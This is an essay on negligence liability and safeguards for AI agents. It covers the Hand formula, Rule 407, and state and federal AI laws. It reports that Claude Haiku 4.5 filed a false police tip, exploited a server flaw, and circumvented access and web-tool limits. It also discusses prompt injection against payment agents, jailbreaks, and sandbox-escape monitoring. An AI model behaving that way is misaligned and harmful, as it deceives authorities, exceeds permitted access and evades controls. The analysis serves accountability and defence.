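On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it came to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form, leaving the name and contact fields blank. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes part of the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area."

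Anthropic told the police about the false tip on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip until then. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that police officials then met Anthropic's representatives.

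The tip apparently injured nobody, so a negligence claim would have nothing to compensate. But if it had got past the spam filter and detectives had spent August investigating an innocent man who matched the description, a phone call in July could have spared him most of the investigation.

American law already recognises that a duty of care can continue after an accident. Under section 39 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, someone whose conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent or minimise that harm, even if the original conduct wasn't careless. The rule clearly applies when an agent enters the wrong dose in a patient's record. It fits less well when an agent sends police a false tip, because the likely harm isn't physical. In either case, a company can't warn anyone until it discovers what its agent has done, so reasonable care has to include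 checking the agent's actions.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described the false tip as part of a wider pattern. Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around limits on its web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and notified each government agency involved. It did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A company can therefore notify those affected without publishing details that would help others repeat the incident.

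A search of old records can miss incidents. Anthropic's first search for security incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. In August, while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, from runs that also had internet access. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

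Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5^4 ≈ 0.06). A company can get a better estimate by planting a few hundred artificial incidents in its records and counting how many the search finds.

Monitoring while the agent works can catch a problem sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It probably wouldn't have stopped the false tip, though, because that model was supposed to be using real web pages. A check before the agent submitted any form to an outsider would have been more useful.

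Incident reports should list both the date a company discovered a problem and the date it told the people affected. If discovery took too long, the company needs better monitoring. If it waited weeks to tell people after discovering the problem, it needs to give someone the authority to decide when to notify them.

### When records prove that a company knew

A test report can show both that a company looked for danger and that it ignored what it found. *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* was a California case about a Ford Pinto that caught fire after a rear-end collision. The jury heard evidence that crash tests had revealed the fuel system's weakness and that Ford had not adopted cheap fixes. It awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced this to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981.

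A company can exercise reasonable care without removing every risk it finds, but it needs a reason for leaving one in place. If a test shows that the invoice agent sometimes pays duplicate invoices, the company could record how often this happens, what a fix would cost, which limit it will use in the meantime and when it will review the problem again. A jury may still dislike the decision, but it is easier to defend than ignoring the test result.

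Ramakrishnan worries that developers will respond by investigating less. Plaintiffs need evidence of carelessness, and much of the best evidence is in the developer's own files. A developer that studies a strange new behaviour creates documents that a plaintiff can use, especially if it can't find a fix. Publishing the findings adds to the developer's legal risk, because it makes future harm of the same kind easier to foresee.

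Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing because society relies heavily on developers to discover what frontier models might do. He concludes that liability alone is inadequate and "in certain respects perverse".

Ramakrishnan's argument is weakest for familiar dangers. Negligence law considers what a company should have known, so a deployer that never tested for prompt injection can't plead ignorance of it. If nobody has described a risk yet, a plaintiff would struggle to show that a reasonable developer would have looked for it, or that looking would have prevented the injury. The argument is strongest for these undescribed risks, which may also be the ones that most need investigation.

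Anthropic's disclosures suggest that fear of lawsuits doesn't always stop a company from investigating and publishing what it finds. The company searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published findings that a plaintiff could quote. It may have had other reasons to publish, such as its reputation or its relations with the government. The example doesn't show how common such openness is, because a company that decided not to look would have nothing to publish.

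### What legal privilege can protect

Companies sometimes try to reduce this risk by having lawyers run their investigations. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. The invoice firm could keep its lawyer's opinion of a failed test confidential, but a witness would still have to answer truthfully if asked whether the test failed.

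A separate rule, the work-product doctrine, protects documents prepared because of expected litigation. Routine safety tests usually don't qualify, because a company would run them anyway. After a data breach at Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers arranged for the security firm Mandiant to investigate. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report because it found that the bank would have obtained a similar one without the prospect of a lawsuit.

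A firm that uses its safeguard tests to show a jury it was careful generally can't use privilege to withhold the parts of those tests that went badly. The most sensible arrangement is probably to keep ordinary test reports as business records, written assuming a plaintiff will read them, and to ask for legal advice in separate documents.

### Later repairs

A company that fixes a safeguard after an accident also has little reason to fear that the fix will be treated as an admission that the old one was inadequate. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, if a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the plaintiff can't use that measure to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning.

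Suppose the invoice agent pays a fraudster in June, and in July the firm starts requiring a phone call before any payment over $1,000. The victim can't use the new rule to prove that the firm was careless in June. But if the firm claims that calling would have been impossible, the victim can use the rule to show that it was feasible. The victim may also be able to use the rule to contradict a witness.

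Rule 407 has limits that matter for agents:

- It protects the repair and not what the company knew beforehand. A test report from March that predicted the June fraud would still be admissible, if it met the other rules of evidence.
- Many courts don't extend it to the investigation that led to the repair.
- It covers only measures taken after the injury in the lawsuit. If the agent pays another fraudster in September, the July repair came first, and that victim can ask why it didn't work.
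- State rules differ. California has a similar rule for negligence, but its supreme court held in 1974 that the rule doesn't apply to strict product liability.

So Rule 407 gives companies a good reason to repair a safeguard after someone has been hurt, but much less reason to look for dangers that haven't hurt anyone, which is Ramakrishnan's concern.

### Duties to keep records

A legal duty to keep records weakens the incentive to avoid creating them. The EU's AI Act requires the automatic logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents. A legislature can also reward companies for looking for violations, as Texas does by giving them a defence for those they find through their own testing.

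A company can keep perfect logs and still never run the experiment that would reveal a new danger. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulation before harm occurs, with government institutions or credibly neutral experts given the power to check that developers are investigating risks properly. A developer that avoided an awkward test would then have to explain the omission to reviewers with enough expertise to notice it.

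## Judging whether the safeguards amount to reasonable care

If a company builds and tests safeguards but its agent harms somebody anyway, a jury may have to decide whether the company did enough. Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was little if any case law on companies developing general-purpose frontier models. Lawyers will therefore rely on older tests, the two most famous of which come from barge accidents.

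### The Hand formula

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. The case concerned the Anna C, a barge that sank in January 1944 with a cargo of flour. A tug's crew had adjusted the barge's mooring lines badly, and six barges drifted off together. The Anna C hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The bargee, the worker who looked after the barge, had left 21 hours before it broke loose.

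The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless too. Judge Learned Hand went through a century of decisions about absent bargees and found no general rule. He thought there couldn't be one, because the owner's duty depended on three things that varied from case to case: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of taking adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is negligent if

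B < P × L

Hand applied the formula without figures. He noted that workers were constantly moving barges around that part of the harbour, in the short days of January and the rush of wartime, so somebody was likely to make a mistake. Against that, he wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He concluded only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away.

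The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking. It bore none of the loss from the collision, because the tug's crew would have ignored a bargee who objected to how they handled the lines. Similarly, a missing safeguard should count against an AI company only for harm that the safeguard would have prevented.

For an AI agent, the burden of precautions (B) includes the price of the software, the delays that approval steps add to urgent payments, and the legitimate requests that classifiers refuse. Some of these burdens fall on outsiders, such as patients who might have benefited from a biologist's research if a classifier hadn't blocked it. Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because it takes more account of such benefits to outsiders than the alternatives do.

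### Applying the formula to each precaution

A court needs to apply the formula to each added precaution separately, because a very useful safeguard can hide the poor value of another one. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021), written by a legal research group for disputes over data security, puts this into the formula itself. The security consultancy HALOCK gives the Sedona version as

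B₂ − B₁ < (P × H)₁ − (P × H)₂

H is the harm, 1 stands for the safeguards the company had, and 2 stands for the alternative. If the inequality holds, the alternative would have reduced harm by more than it raised costs, so the company was unreasonable not to use it.

Here is an invented example. A bookkeeping company uses an agent to pay 10,000 bills a year for its clients, with no spending caps. The agent receives 200 emails a year that contain planted instructions, and it follows 1% of them, the highest rate that a clean test of 300 attacks can't rule out. Each successful attack costs a client $40,000. (The example sets aside the rule against claims for pure economic loss.) The expected loss is

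200 × 0.01 × $40,000 = $80,000 a year

The company could have someone review the 600 payments a year that go to new payees. At $2 each, the reviews would cost $1,200. They would prevent 90% of the loss, or $72,000, because most frauds direct money to an account the company has never paid before. A company that didn't do the reviews would be negligent under the formula, because they cost much less than the loss they would prevent.

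The company could also review all 10,000 payments, which would cost $20,000 and save $76,000 compared with no review. But the first 600 reviews account for $72,000 of that saving. The other 9,400 would cost $18,800 and save only $4,000 more, so the formula doesn't require them.

A client who lost money to one of the remaining frauds could truthfully say that a full review might have caught it. That would help prove causation, but it wouldn't prove that the company was careless.

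### When P and L are uncertain

The example depends heavily on the 1% figure, which is only an upper limit from a test. The next table varies the rate at which the agent follows planted instructions and keeps everything else the same.

| Rate | Expected yearly loss | Saved by reviewing new payees ($1,200) | Saved by reviewing the rest ($18,800) | What the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $800,000 | $720,000 | $40,000 | Both |
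| 1% | $80,000 | $72,000 | $4,000 | New payees only |
| 0.1% | $8,000 | $7,200 | $400 | New payees only |
| 0.01% | $800 | $720 | $40 | Neither |

Reviewing new payees is worthwhile if attacks succeed more than about 0.017% of the time, or once in 6,000 attempts. Reviewing the rest is worthwhile only if the success rate is above 4.7%. Experts could therefore disagree widely about P and still agree that new payees should be reviewed, but a fairly ordinary disagreement could change whether reviewing the rest is worthwhile. A company that had tested only 30 attacks, all of which failed, couldn't rule out a success rate of 10%, and a plaintiff would say that it should have reviewed everything or tested more.

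L is uncertain too. If the average fraud cost $188,000 instead of $40,000, reviewing every payment would break even at the 1% rate. A spending cap puts a known limit on L. If no attack could take more than $5,000, the expected loss at the 1% rate would be at most $10,000, and the extra 9,400 reviews would prevent only about $500 of it.

The 90% figure also depends on the reviewer paying attention. In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the company's reviewer caught only that share of the frauds involving new payees, reviewing payments to new payees would still save about $9,800 (13.6% of $72,000) at a cost of $1,200. But the testers also became less careful as they saw more prompts, so reviewing all 10,000 payments could leave the company worse off. If the extra work reduced the share of losses stopped by the original 600 reviews from 90% to 80%,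 the company would lose $8,000 of its savings to gain $4,000.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests using the AI system to get better estimates of P and L. Many systems log risk scores or warnings, which a plaintiff could use to show what a reasonable company would have foreseen. If screening software had rated an invoice 90% likely to be fraudulent and the agent paid it anyway, the company would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the fraud. But such a score isn't a reliable probability until someone compares past scores with actual outcomes. The proposal might also encourage companies to log fewer warnings, much as Ramakrishnan fears that liability discourages them from investigating risks.

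Mukherjee and Chang argue that a developer can't claim ignorance of a risk that appears in its model's training data. This seems too broad. Training data drawn from much of the internet describes nearly every known danger, so almost any harm would count as foreseeable.

A company should be careful with this kind of arithmetic when the possible loss is an injury or a death. The formula still applies, but the Ford Pinto case showed that jurors may react harshly to a company that knew about a deadly weakness and left out a cheap fix.

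### Industry custom

A jury can compare a company's safeguards with industry custom more easily than it can weigh estimates of the probability and size of a loss. If a company's competitors all use a safeguard, the company will have trouble arguing that it was impractical. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. Following them helps a defendant less, since the whole industry might be careless.

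The classic authority for this is the Second Circuit's *The Tj Hooper* (1932), another opinion by Hand. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale hit them off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. Four other tows had already taken shelter after that morning's forecast. The evening forecast was worse, but the two tugs missed it because the only radios on board were the captains' own and weren't working.

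Judge Hand held the tugs responsible. He wrote that common practice is usually reasonable, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts have the final say on what care requires. An adequate radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and the master of a slow tow could use it to learn of dangers he had no other way to discover.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes going without a working radio as common practice at the time, as accounts of the case usually do. Hand was more cautious and found "no custom at all" about radios, because one line supplied them and the others left the matter to their crews. He therefore didn't have to condemn a whole trade, and could say that the owners who thought radios necessary were right and the others "too slack".

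Some courts have found defendants negligent even though they followed the usual practice in their field. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's supreme court held ophthalmologists negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, even though the profession didn't routinely test people of that age. But judges don't do this lightly. In a 1996 case about boat building, the First Circuit wanted a good reason before finding that a whole trade's practice fell short of reasonable care.

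Hand's narrower point is probably more useful to people suing over AI agents, because they can point to companies that already use the missing safeguard instead of having to persuade a court that the whole industry is careless. For example, Claude Code and Codex can both send risky actions to an automatic reviewer, so the maker of a coding agent that ran every command unchecked would have to explain why it didn't offer something similar. The maker could point out that many users turn such checks off, but a common practice isn't necessarily reasonable.

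The plaintiff would also have to show that the safeguard would have changed the outcome. In the tug case, the master of the Montrose testified that he would have sought shelter if he had received a report much like the evening forecast. In a case about an AI agent, an expert could replay the attack several times with the missing safeguard switched on to see whether it still succeeded.

### A feasible safer design

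If a court treats an AI agent as a product, the plaintiff can also argue that its design was defective. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and the product was not reasonably safe without it. This test is close to the Hand formula, except that the plaintiff usually has to propose a specific alternative design. Some states also let a plaintiff win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

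The deletion of PocketOS's database shows what good evidence of an alternative might look like. A plaintiff could argue that delaying deletions through the API was obviously feasible, since Railway already delayed those made through its website. Rule 407, which restricts evidence of later repairs, wouldn't keep this out, because the website's delay came before the accident. (Whether a hosting service counts as a product is a separate problem.)

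The alternative must also leave the product able to do its job. CaMeL, a design that sets an agent's plan before the agent reads any outside text, would suit the bookkeeping agent because paying a bill involves much the same steps each time. It would not suit a general assistant that has to plan as it goes, and the developer of such an assistant could fairly argue that the plaintiff was proposing a different product.

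A warning doesn't replace a safer design if the company could reasonably have removed the danger. Mukherjee and Chang cite *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), in which a federal appeals court held Goodyear liable for a high-speed crash. Its tyres were rated for 85 miles an hour, but the company could have foreseen that someone would put them on a sports car and drive faster. Terms of use that forbid jailbreaking are a similar warning, and they don't excuse a developer from preparing for people who ignore them.

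### Safeguards that are easy to get around

Mukherjee and Chang apply this reasoning to jailbreaks. They would treat an AI system's features as evidence about its developers, so its safeguards would be evidence of how much care the developers took. "Brittle" safeguards, which users can easily get around, would show an unreasonable design choice if sturdier ones were feasible. Failure to test for jailbreaks would be strong evidence of breach.

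They illustrate this with three cases. If a sophisticated user jailbreaks a well-protected model, most of the blame falls on the user. If a naive user makes a harmless request and safeguards known to be weak fail predictably, most of the blame falls on the developer. If the developer released a model with known weaknesses and the user failed to add readily available protection, a court would divide the blame between them.

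These examples leave out what may be the most common dispute, in which a malicious user gets past weak safeguards with an old trick. Mukherjee and Chang accept that a manufacturer must design against foreseeable misuse, which suggests that the developer should share the blame. The user's bad intentions would affect how the jury divided responsibility, but they wouldn't make the weak safeguards reasonable.

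Deciding what counts as brittle is harder. Any safeguard looks brittle after somebody has beaten it, and the UK's AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Mukherjee and Chang rely on *Jailbroken*, a 2023 paper by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, to argue that these failures are predictable. *Jailbroken* also found that weaknesses persisted even in extensively red-teamed models. That makes jailbreaks easier to foresee, but also suggests testing and patching may not be enough to stop them. The developer is careless only if it could have done better at a reasonable cost.

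A jury could better judge how brittle a safeguard is by asking how much effort the attack took, whether the method was already public, and how long the developer had known about it. A safeguard that takes an expert 30 hours to break is much better evidence of care than one a teenager can break by copying a method from a forum. But once the expert publishes the method, the jury has to reassess the effort required, because people without that expertise can then copy it.

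The jury should also consider the safeguards together. A model that often follows planted instructions may be acceptable if the payment software rejects every payment the attacker wants, but the same model would be a serious problem if it had unrestricted access to a bank account. So the model's refusal rate alone doesn't prove either care or carelessness.

### Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao would make the jury's job easier by specifying what a careful developer must build. An agent meets Yao's proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard if it has four kinds of features. The table applies them to the bookkeeping agent.

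| Requirement | What the company might build | How it could fail anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation before high-risk actions | A person approves each payment to a new payee | The person approves everything within two seconds |
| Clear information about sources and uncertainty | The screen shows where the bank details came from | Every payment carries the same warning, so nobody reads it |
| Checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, which Yao calls "runtime grounding" | A second model compares each payment with the client's instructions | The second model reads the fraudster's email and believes it |
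| Logs that nobody can secretly alter | Software records every payment and approval | The log leaves out the emails that the agent read |

Yao's main argument for the standard is that courts could apply it without much expertise in machine learning. An expert could inspect the code, the logs and the interface and report whether each feature was there. Missing or self-serving logs would count as evidence of a defective design, and could shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled the logging. Companies would also know in advance what to build, which the Hand formula doesn't specify.

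The difficulty is in the last column of the table. Yao says that whether these features are present is a matter of "system design, not statistical inference", but judging whether they work often requires statistics. Anthropic's testers saw a confirmation gate every time and still approved most of the dangerous commands. A court that checked only whether the gate existed would have missed this failure.

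Yao partly accepts this, acknowledging that users may get used to confirmation gates, that uncertainty displays may overload them, and that frequent checks may encourage users to find ways around them. Nobody has yet tested the standard against court decisions or studied whether its features make people more careful. The standard also calls for "proportionate" checks and a "meaningful" chance to review, and a court can't judge either just by confirming that a feature exists.

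A checklist can also require too much. Yao would require confirmation for any financially material action. If a court decided that every client's bill was material, the bookkeeping company would have to review all 10,000 payments, including the 9,400 that aren't worth reviewing under the Hand formula. The court would need something like the formula to decide which payments are material.

The standard makes it easier to show that a company was careless than that it was careful. If an agent could make irreversible payments to strangers with no cap, no approval step and no log, a jury could see the problem without statistics. But a company that had these safeguards would still have to show that they worked.

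Kierans and colleagues make a similar point, citing research that found Japan's system of nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious problems persisted despite formal compliance. They want AI companies to document how they deal with new risks and why they accept particular trade-offs, instead of treating compliance as a checklist.

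The bookkeeping company could do this fairly cheaply by adding a few fake invoices to the review queue each month, with the payments disabled, and counting how many the reviewer caught. If she caught only half, it could give her fewer payments to review or a clearer screen, and then test again. A record of those changes would be much better evidence of care than a screenshot of the approval button.

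### How fast the standard moves

A jury should judge a company by what was reasonable when it acted, but what counts as reasonable can change quickly for AI agents. One reason is that the burden of taking precautions (B) falls. Anthropic cut the computing cost of its weapons classifiers by more than 96% in a year. A developer that could reasonably have rejected such a classifier as too expensive in 2025 might not be able to justify doing so in 2026, even if few of its competitors had adopted one.

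P can also rise or fall over time. A newly published attack can raise it by making an existing safeguard much less effective, while a better model may lower it and make an approval step less necessary. A company that decided not to review new payees should reconsider when the agent's model changes or someone discovers a new way to fool the agent.

Industry custom usually changes more slowly, although a large developer can speed it up by changing a default. When Anthropic made automatic review the default for many Claude Code users, it gave plaintiffs evidence that such review was practical at scale. Other developers didn't immediately become negligent for lacking it, because they might have had a better safeguard or needed time to build and test their own. But needing more time becomes a weaker excuse with each month that passes.

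As Choi notes, a promising research result doesn't create a duty by itself. But at some point before every company has adopted a safeguard, it becomes something a reasonable company would use. The tug case suggests that this can happen well before most of the industry has it, at least when the safeguard is cheap, reliable and good at preventing a serious loss.

Courts will be slow to say where that point is. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that tort cases often take years to reach a final judgment and that most viable claims settle first. By the time a court rules, it may be hard to remember what was available when the accident happened. Hand wrote in 1932 that a tug owner could "now" get a suitable radio at small cost, but the tugs had sailed in 1928. An AI company can guard against this problem by keeping dated records of which safeguards it considered, what they cost and how well they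 worked at the time.

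## What statutes, standards and insurers require or reward

A company building an agent can learn some of the rules before anyone sues it. Legislatures have passed laws about AI safeguards, standards bodies have listed the controls they think agents need, and insurers have begun to decide which AI losses they will cover.

The legal effect of good safeguards varies widely between these rules. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to have safeguards and fines those that break their own safety promises. An Ohio law gives companies with good data security a defence when customers sue over a breach. Product liability rules usually let a court take safeguards into account. The difference matters most to the person the agent has hurt, because a rule like Ohio's can defeat a claim that might otherwise have succeeded.

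### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies in full only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in one incident. A cyberattack that an AI system carries out without meaningful human oversight can qualify if it causes that much harm.

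SB 53 lets developers choose their safeguards and doesn't require a particular classifier or a minimum level of resistance to jailbreaks. But if a developer breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, since a promise to "apply appropriate mitigations" is much easier to keep than a promise to block 99% of attacks.

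Following the framework doesn't protect a developer from lawsuits, because SB 53 leaves all duties and remedies under other laws in place. Violating it could make a lawsuit harder to defend. California's Evidence Code presumes that a defendant was careless if its violation of a statute injured someone the statute was meant to protect, in a way the statute was meant to prevent. SB 53 requires developers to comply with their frameworks, so the victims of a catastrophe could argue that a violation triggers this presumption. A firm whose agent paid a fraudster could not plausibly argue the same, since SB 53 doesn't address losses of that size.

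### Colorado's repeal of its duty of care

In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature delayed it and then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, after critics said they would stifle innovation.

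The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) mentions that a legal challenge by x.AI could delay it. The law covers technology that materially influences decisions about people's jobs, education, housing, finances, insurance, health care or public benefits. It would apply to an agent that ranks job applicants, but not to one that pays invoices.

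Developers must tell deployers a system's known limitations and how to monitor it. Both must keep records for at least three years. Someone who receives an adverse decision can ask for "meaningful human review", which the deployer must provide if commercially reasonable. The reviewer needs training, enough information to understand the output and the authority to overrule it. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output".

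That definition is a good description of what an approval step for an agent should involve. A bookkeeper who approves every payment within two seconds would not meet it. A court doesn't have to use the definition in a negligence case about payments, but a plaintiff's lawyer could reasonably quote it.

The new law also removed a defence that the 2024 version offered to companies that found and fixed violations, through red-teaming for example, and followed a recognised framework such as NIST's. Complying with the new law is no defence to a claim under any other law, and product liability law continues to apply. Despite the repeal, ordinary negligence law in Colorado still requires reasonable care, so a person injured by a carelessly built agent can sue as before.

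### Ohio's defence for companies with good data security

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 is the usual model for laws that reward safeguards with a legal defence. It applies to tort claims alleging that poor security led to a breach of personal data. A company can defeat such a claim by proving that it had and followed a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or the CIS Controls, a widely used list of security measures.

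The programme can be scaled to the company's size and resources and the sensitivity of its data, so a small firm doesn't need as large a security department as a bank. When a framework is revised, the company has a year to update its programme. The defence doesn't cover breach of contract, and the act doesn't treat a company as negligent just because it has no programme.

Suppose an Ohio firm's office agent follows instructions hidden in an email and sends clients' social security numbers to a stranger. If the clients sue in negligence, the firm may be able to use this defence, provided its programme covered the agent. A firm that wrote its programme in 2019 and then gave an agent access to every client file would have trouble showing that it did. If the agent paid a fraudster instead, the act wouldn't apply, because it concerns personal data.

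Other states copied the idea with different terms. Utah's version withholds the defence if a company had actual notice of a threat, didn't respond within a reasonable time and suffered a breach because of it. Connecticut's protects companies only from punitive damages. Utah's exception would be particularly useful in a law about agents, because a company could not ignore a failed prompt injection test and still rely on its written programme.

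*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a similar bargain for AI agents, in which companies receive immunity from liability in exchange for measures such as independent audits and public disclosure. The danger is that a weak audit would still bring full immunity. Ohio reduces this risk by making the company prove that it followed its programme, but a court still can't ask for more than the framework requires.

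### What the Texas defences cover

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* looks generous to companies with safeguards. It presumes that a company used reasonable care unless the attorney general rebuts this. A company also avoids liability if someone else used its system in a way the act forbids, or if the company discovered the violation through red-teaming or certain other methods.

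A company that discovers a violation through an internal review has a defence only if it has also substantially complied with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk framework. Following NIST's guidance isn't a defence by itself. The framework requirement applies only to internal reviews, so a company that discovers the same violation through red-teaming doesn't need to have followed one.

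The act's defence for discovering a violation doesn't expressly require the company to fix it. Under a separate provision, the attorney general must give 60 days' notice before suing, and can't sue if the company fixes the violation in that time and documents what it did. If a court finds a violation impossible to cure, the penalty is between $80,000 and $200,000.

However, the defences would do very little for a company whose agent deleted a customer's database. For private companies, the act mostly forbids developing or deploying AI for bad purposes, such as intentionally encouraging suicide or crime, so a merely careless company probably hasn't violated it. (This also makes the presumption of reasonable care rather odd. It may be left over from an earlier draft, which did impose a duty of care.)

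The defences also apply only when the attorney general sues under the act. Private plaintiffs can't sue for a violation, but they can still sue for ordinary negligence, where the act doesn't give the company a presumption of reasonable care. A developer that red-teamed its agent therefore has no statutory defence to a negligence claim in Texas, though its testing would still be evidence of care.

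### Bills before Congress

Congress has passed very little on AI. In August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed one enacted law among the bills it follows, and it concerns intimate images published without consent. The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

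Existing law may not make developers and operators liable for everything an agent does. As Stanciuc notes, the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to get if an agent breaks into a computer without anyone telling it to. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to fill this gap with the AI Agent Accountability Act. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) gives the fullest account of the bill. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it failed to use reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking.

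An Australian man's AI agent allegedly hacked a fitness studio's booking system to get him into a class. If the bill applied, he would probably not be liable, since he seems to have had no idea what the agent would do. The developer would be at greater risk of liability, because large developers test their models' hacking ability before release and a prosecutor could easily prove that they knew about it. The case would then depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, which criminal juries rarely have to decide about software.

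The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* summary lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and unreasonably dangerous products. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes the bill's standard for developers as "failure to exercise reasonable care", and Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that plaintiffs could rely on a reasonable alternative design. Safeguards would therefore matter much as they do under existing law, but plaintiffs could sue in federal court without first having to argue that software is a product.

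Under the AI LEAD Act, a judge would normally dismiss the claims against a deployer that hadn't substantially modified or intentionally misused the system, as long as the developer is in court and can pay. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could have to pay in its place. A small firm using an agent from a failed start-up might then be liable for a design it had no part in, and could recover its loss only through a claim against the bankrupt developer.

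The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to have safeguards that let them stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down completely, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or, short of that, slow a model down or restrict access to it. The bill generally covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Ignoring an emergency shutdown order could cost a company $20 million a day.

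A switch like this is meant for a model that threatens many people for hours or days, and it would not have saved PocketOS's database. The requirement to preserve logs and model weights might help more people, because investigators could use both to work out what a model did.

| Proposal | Effect of safeguards | Who could bring a case | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Evidence about care and design | Federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025, not enacted |
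| AI Agent Accountability Act | Reasonable safeguards against hacking would protect a developer | Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute | Announced on October 1, 2026, not enacted |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Required, with daily fines | The federal government | Introduced in the House in July 2026, not enacted |
| Model Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Factors in deciding whether a model is defective | Injured people, under state product liability law | A template for state legislatures |

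It isn't clear whether Hawley and Murphy formally introduced their bill in October. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported that they had, but Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, used the word "announced". The distinction may not matter for long, because if the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and supporters would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

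### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The last proposal in the table comes from a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would make frontier models products under state law and treat their developers as manufacturers. Its section 7 is unusually specific about safeguards. In deciding whether a model is defective, a court would have to consider these questions, among others:

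- Could a person have understood, directed and overruled the model in time to prevent the harm?
- Were its guardrails reasonably robust against foreseeable jailbreaks, prompt injection and attempts to train its refusals away?
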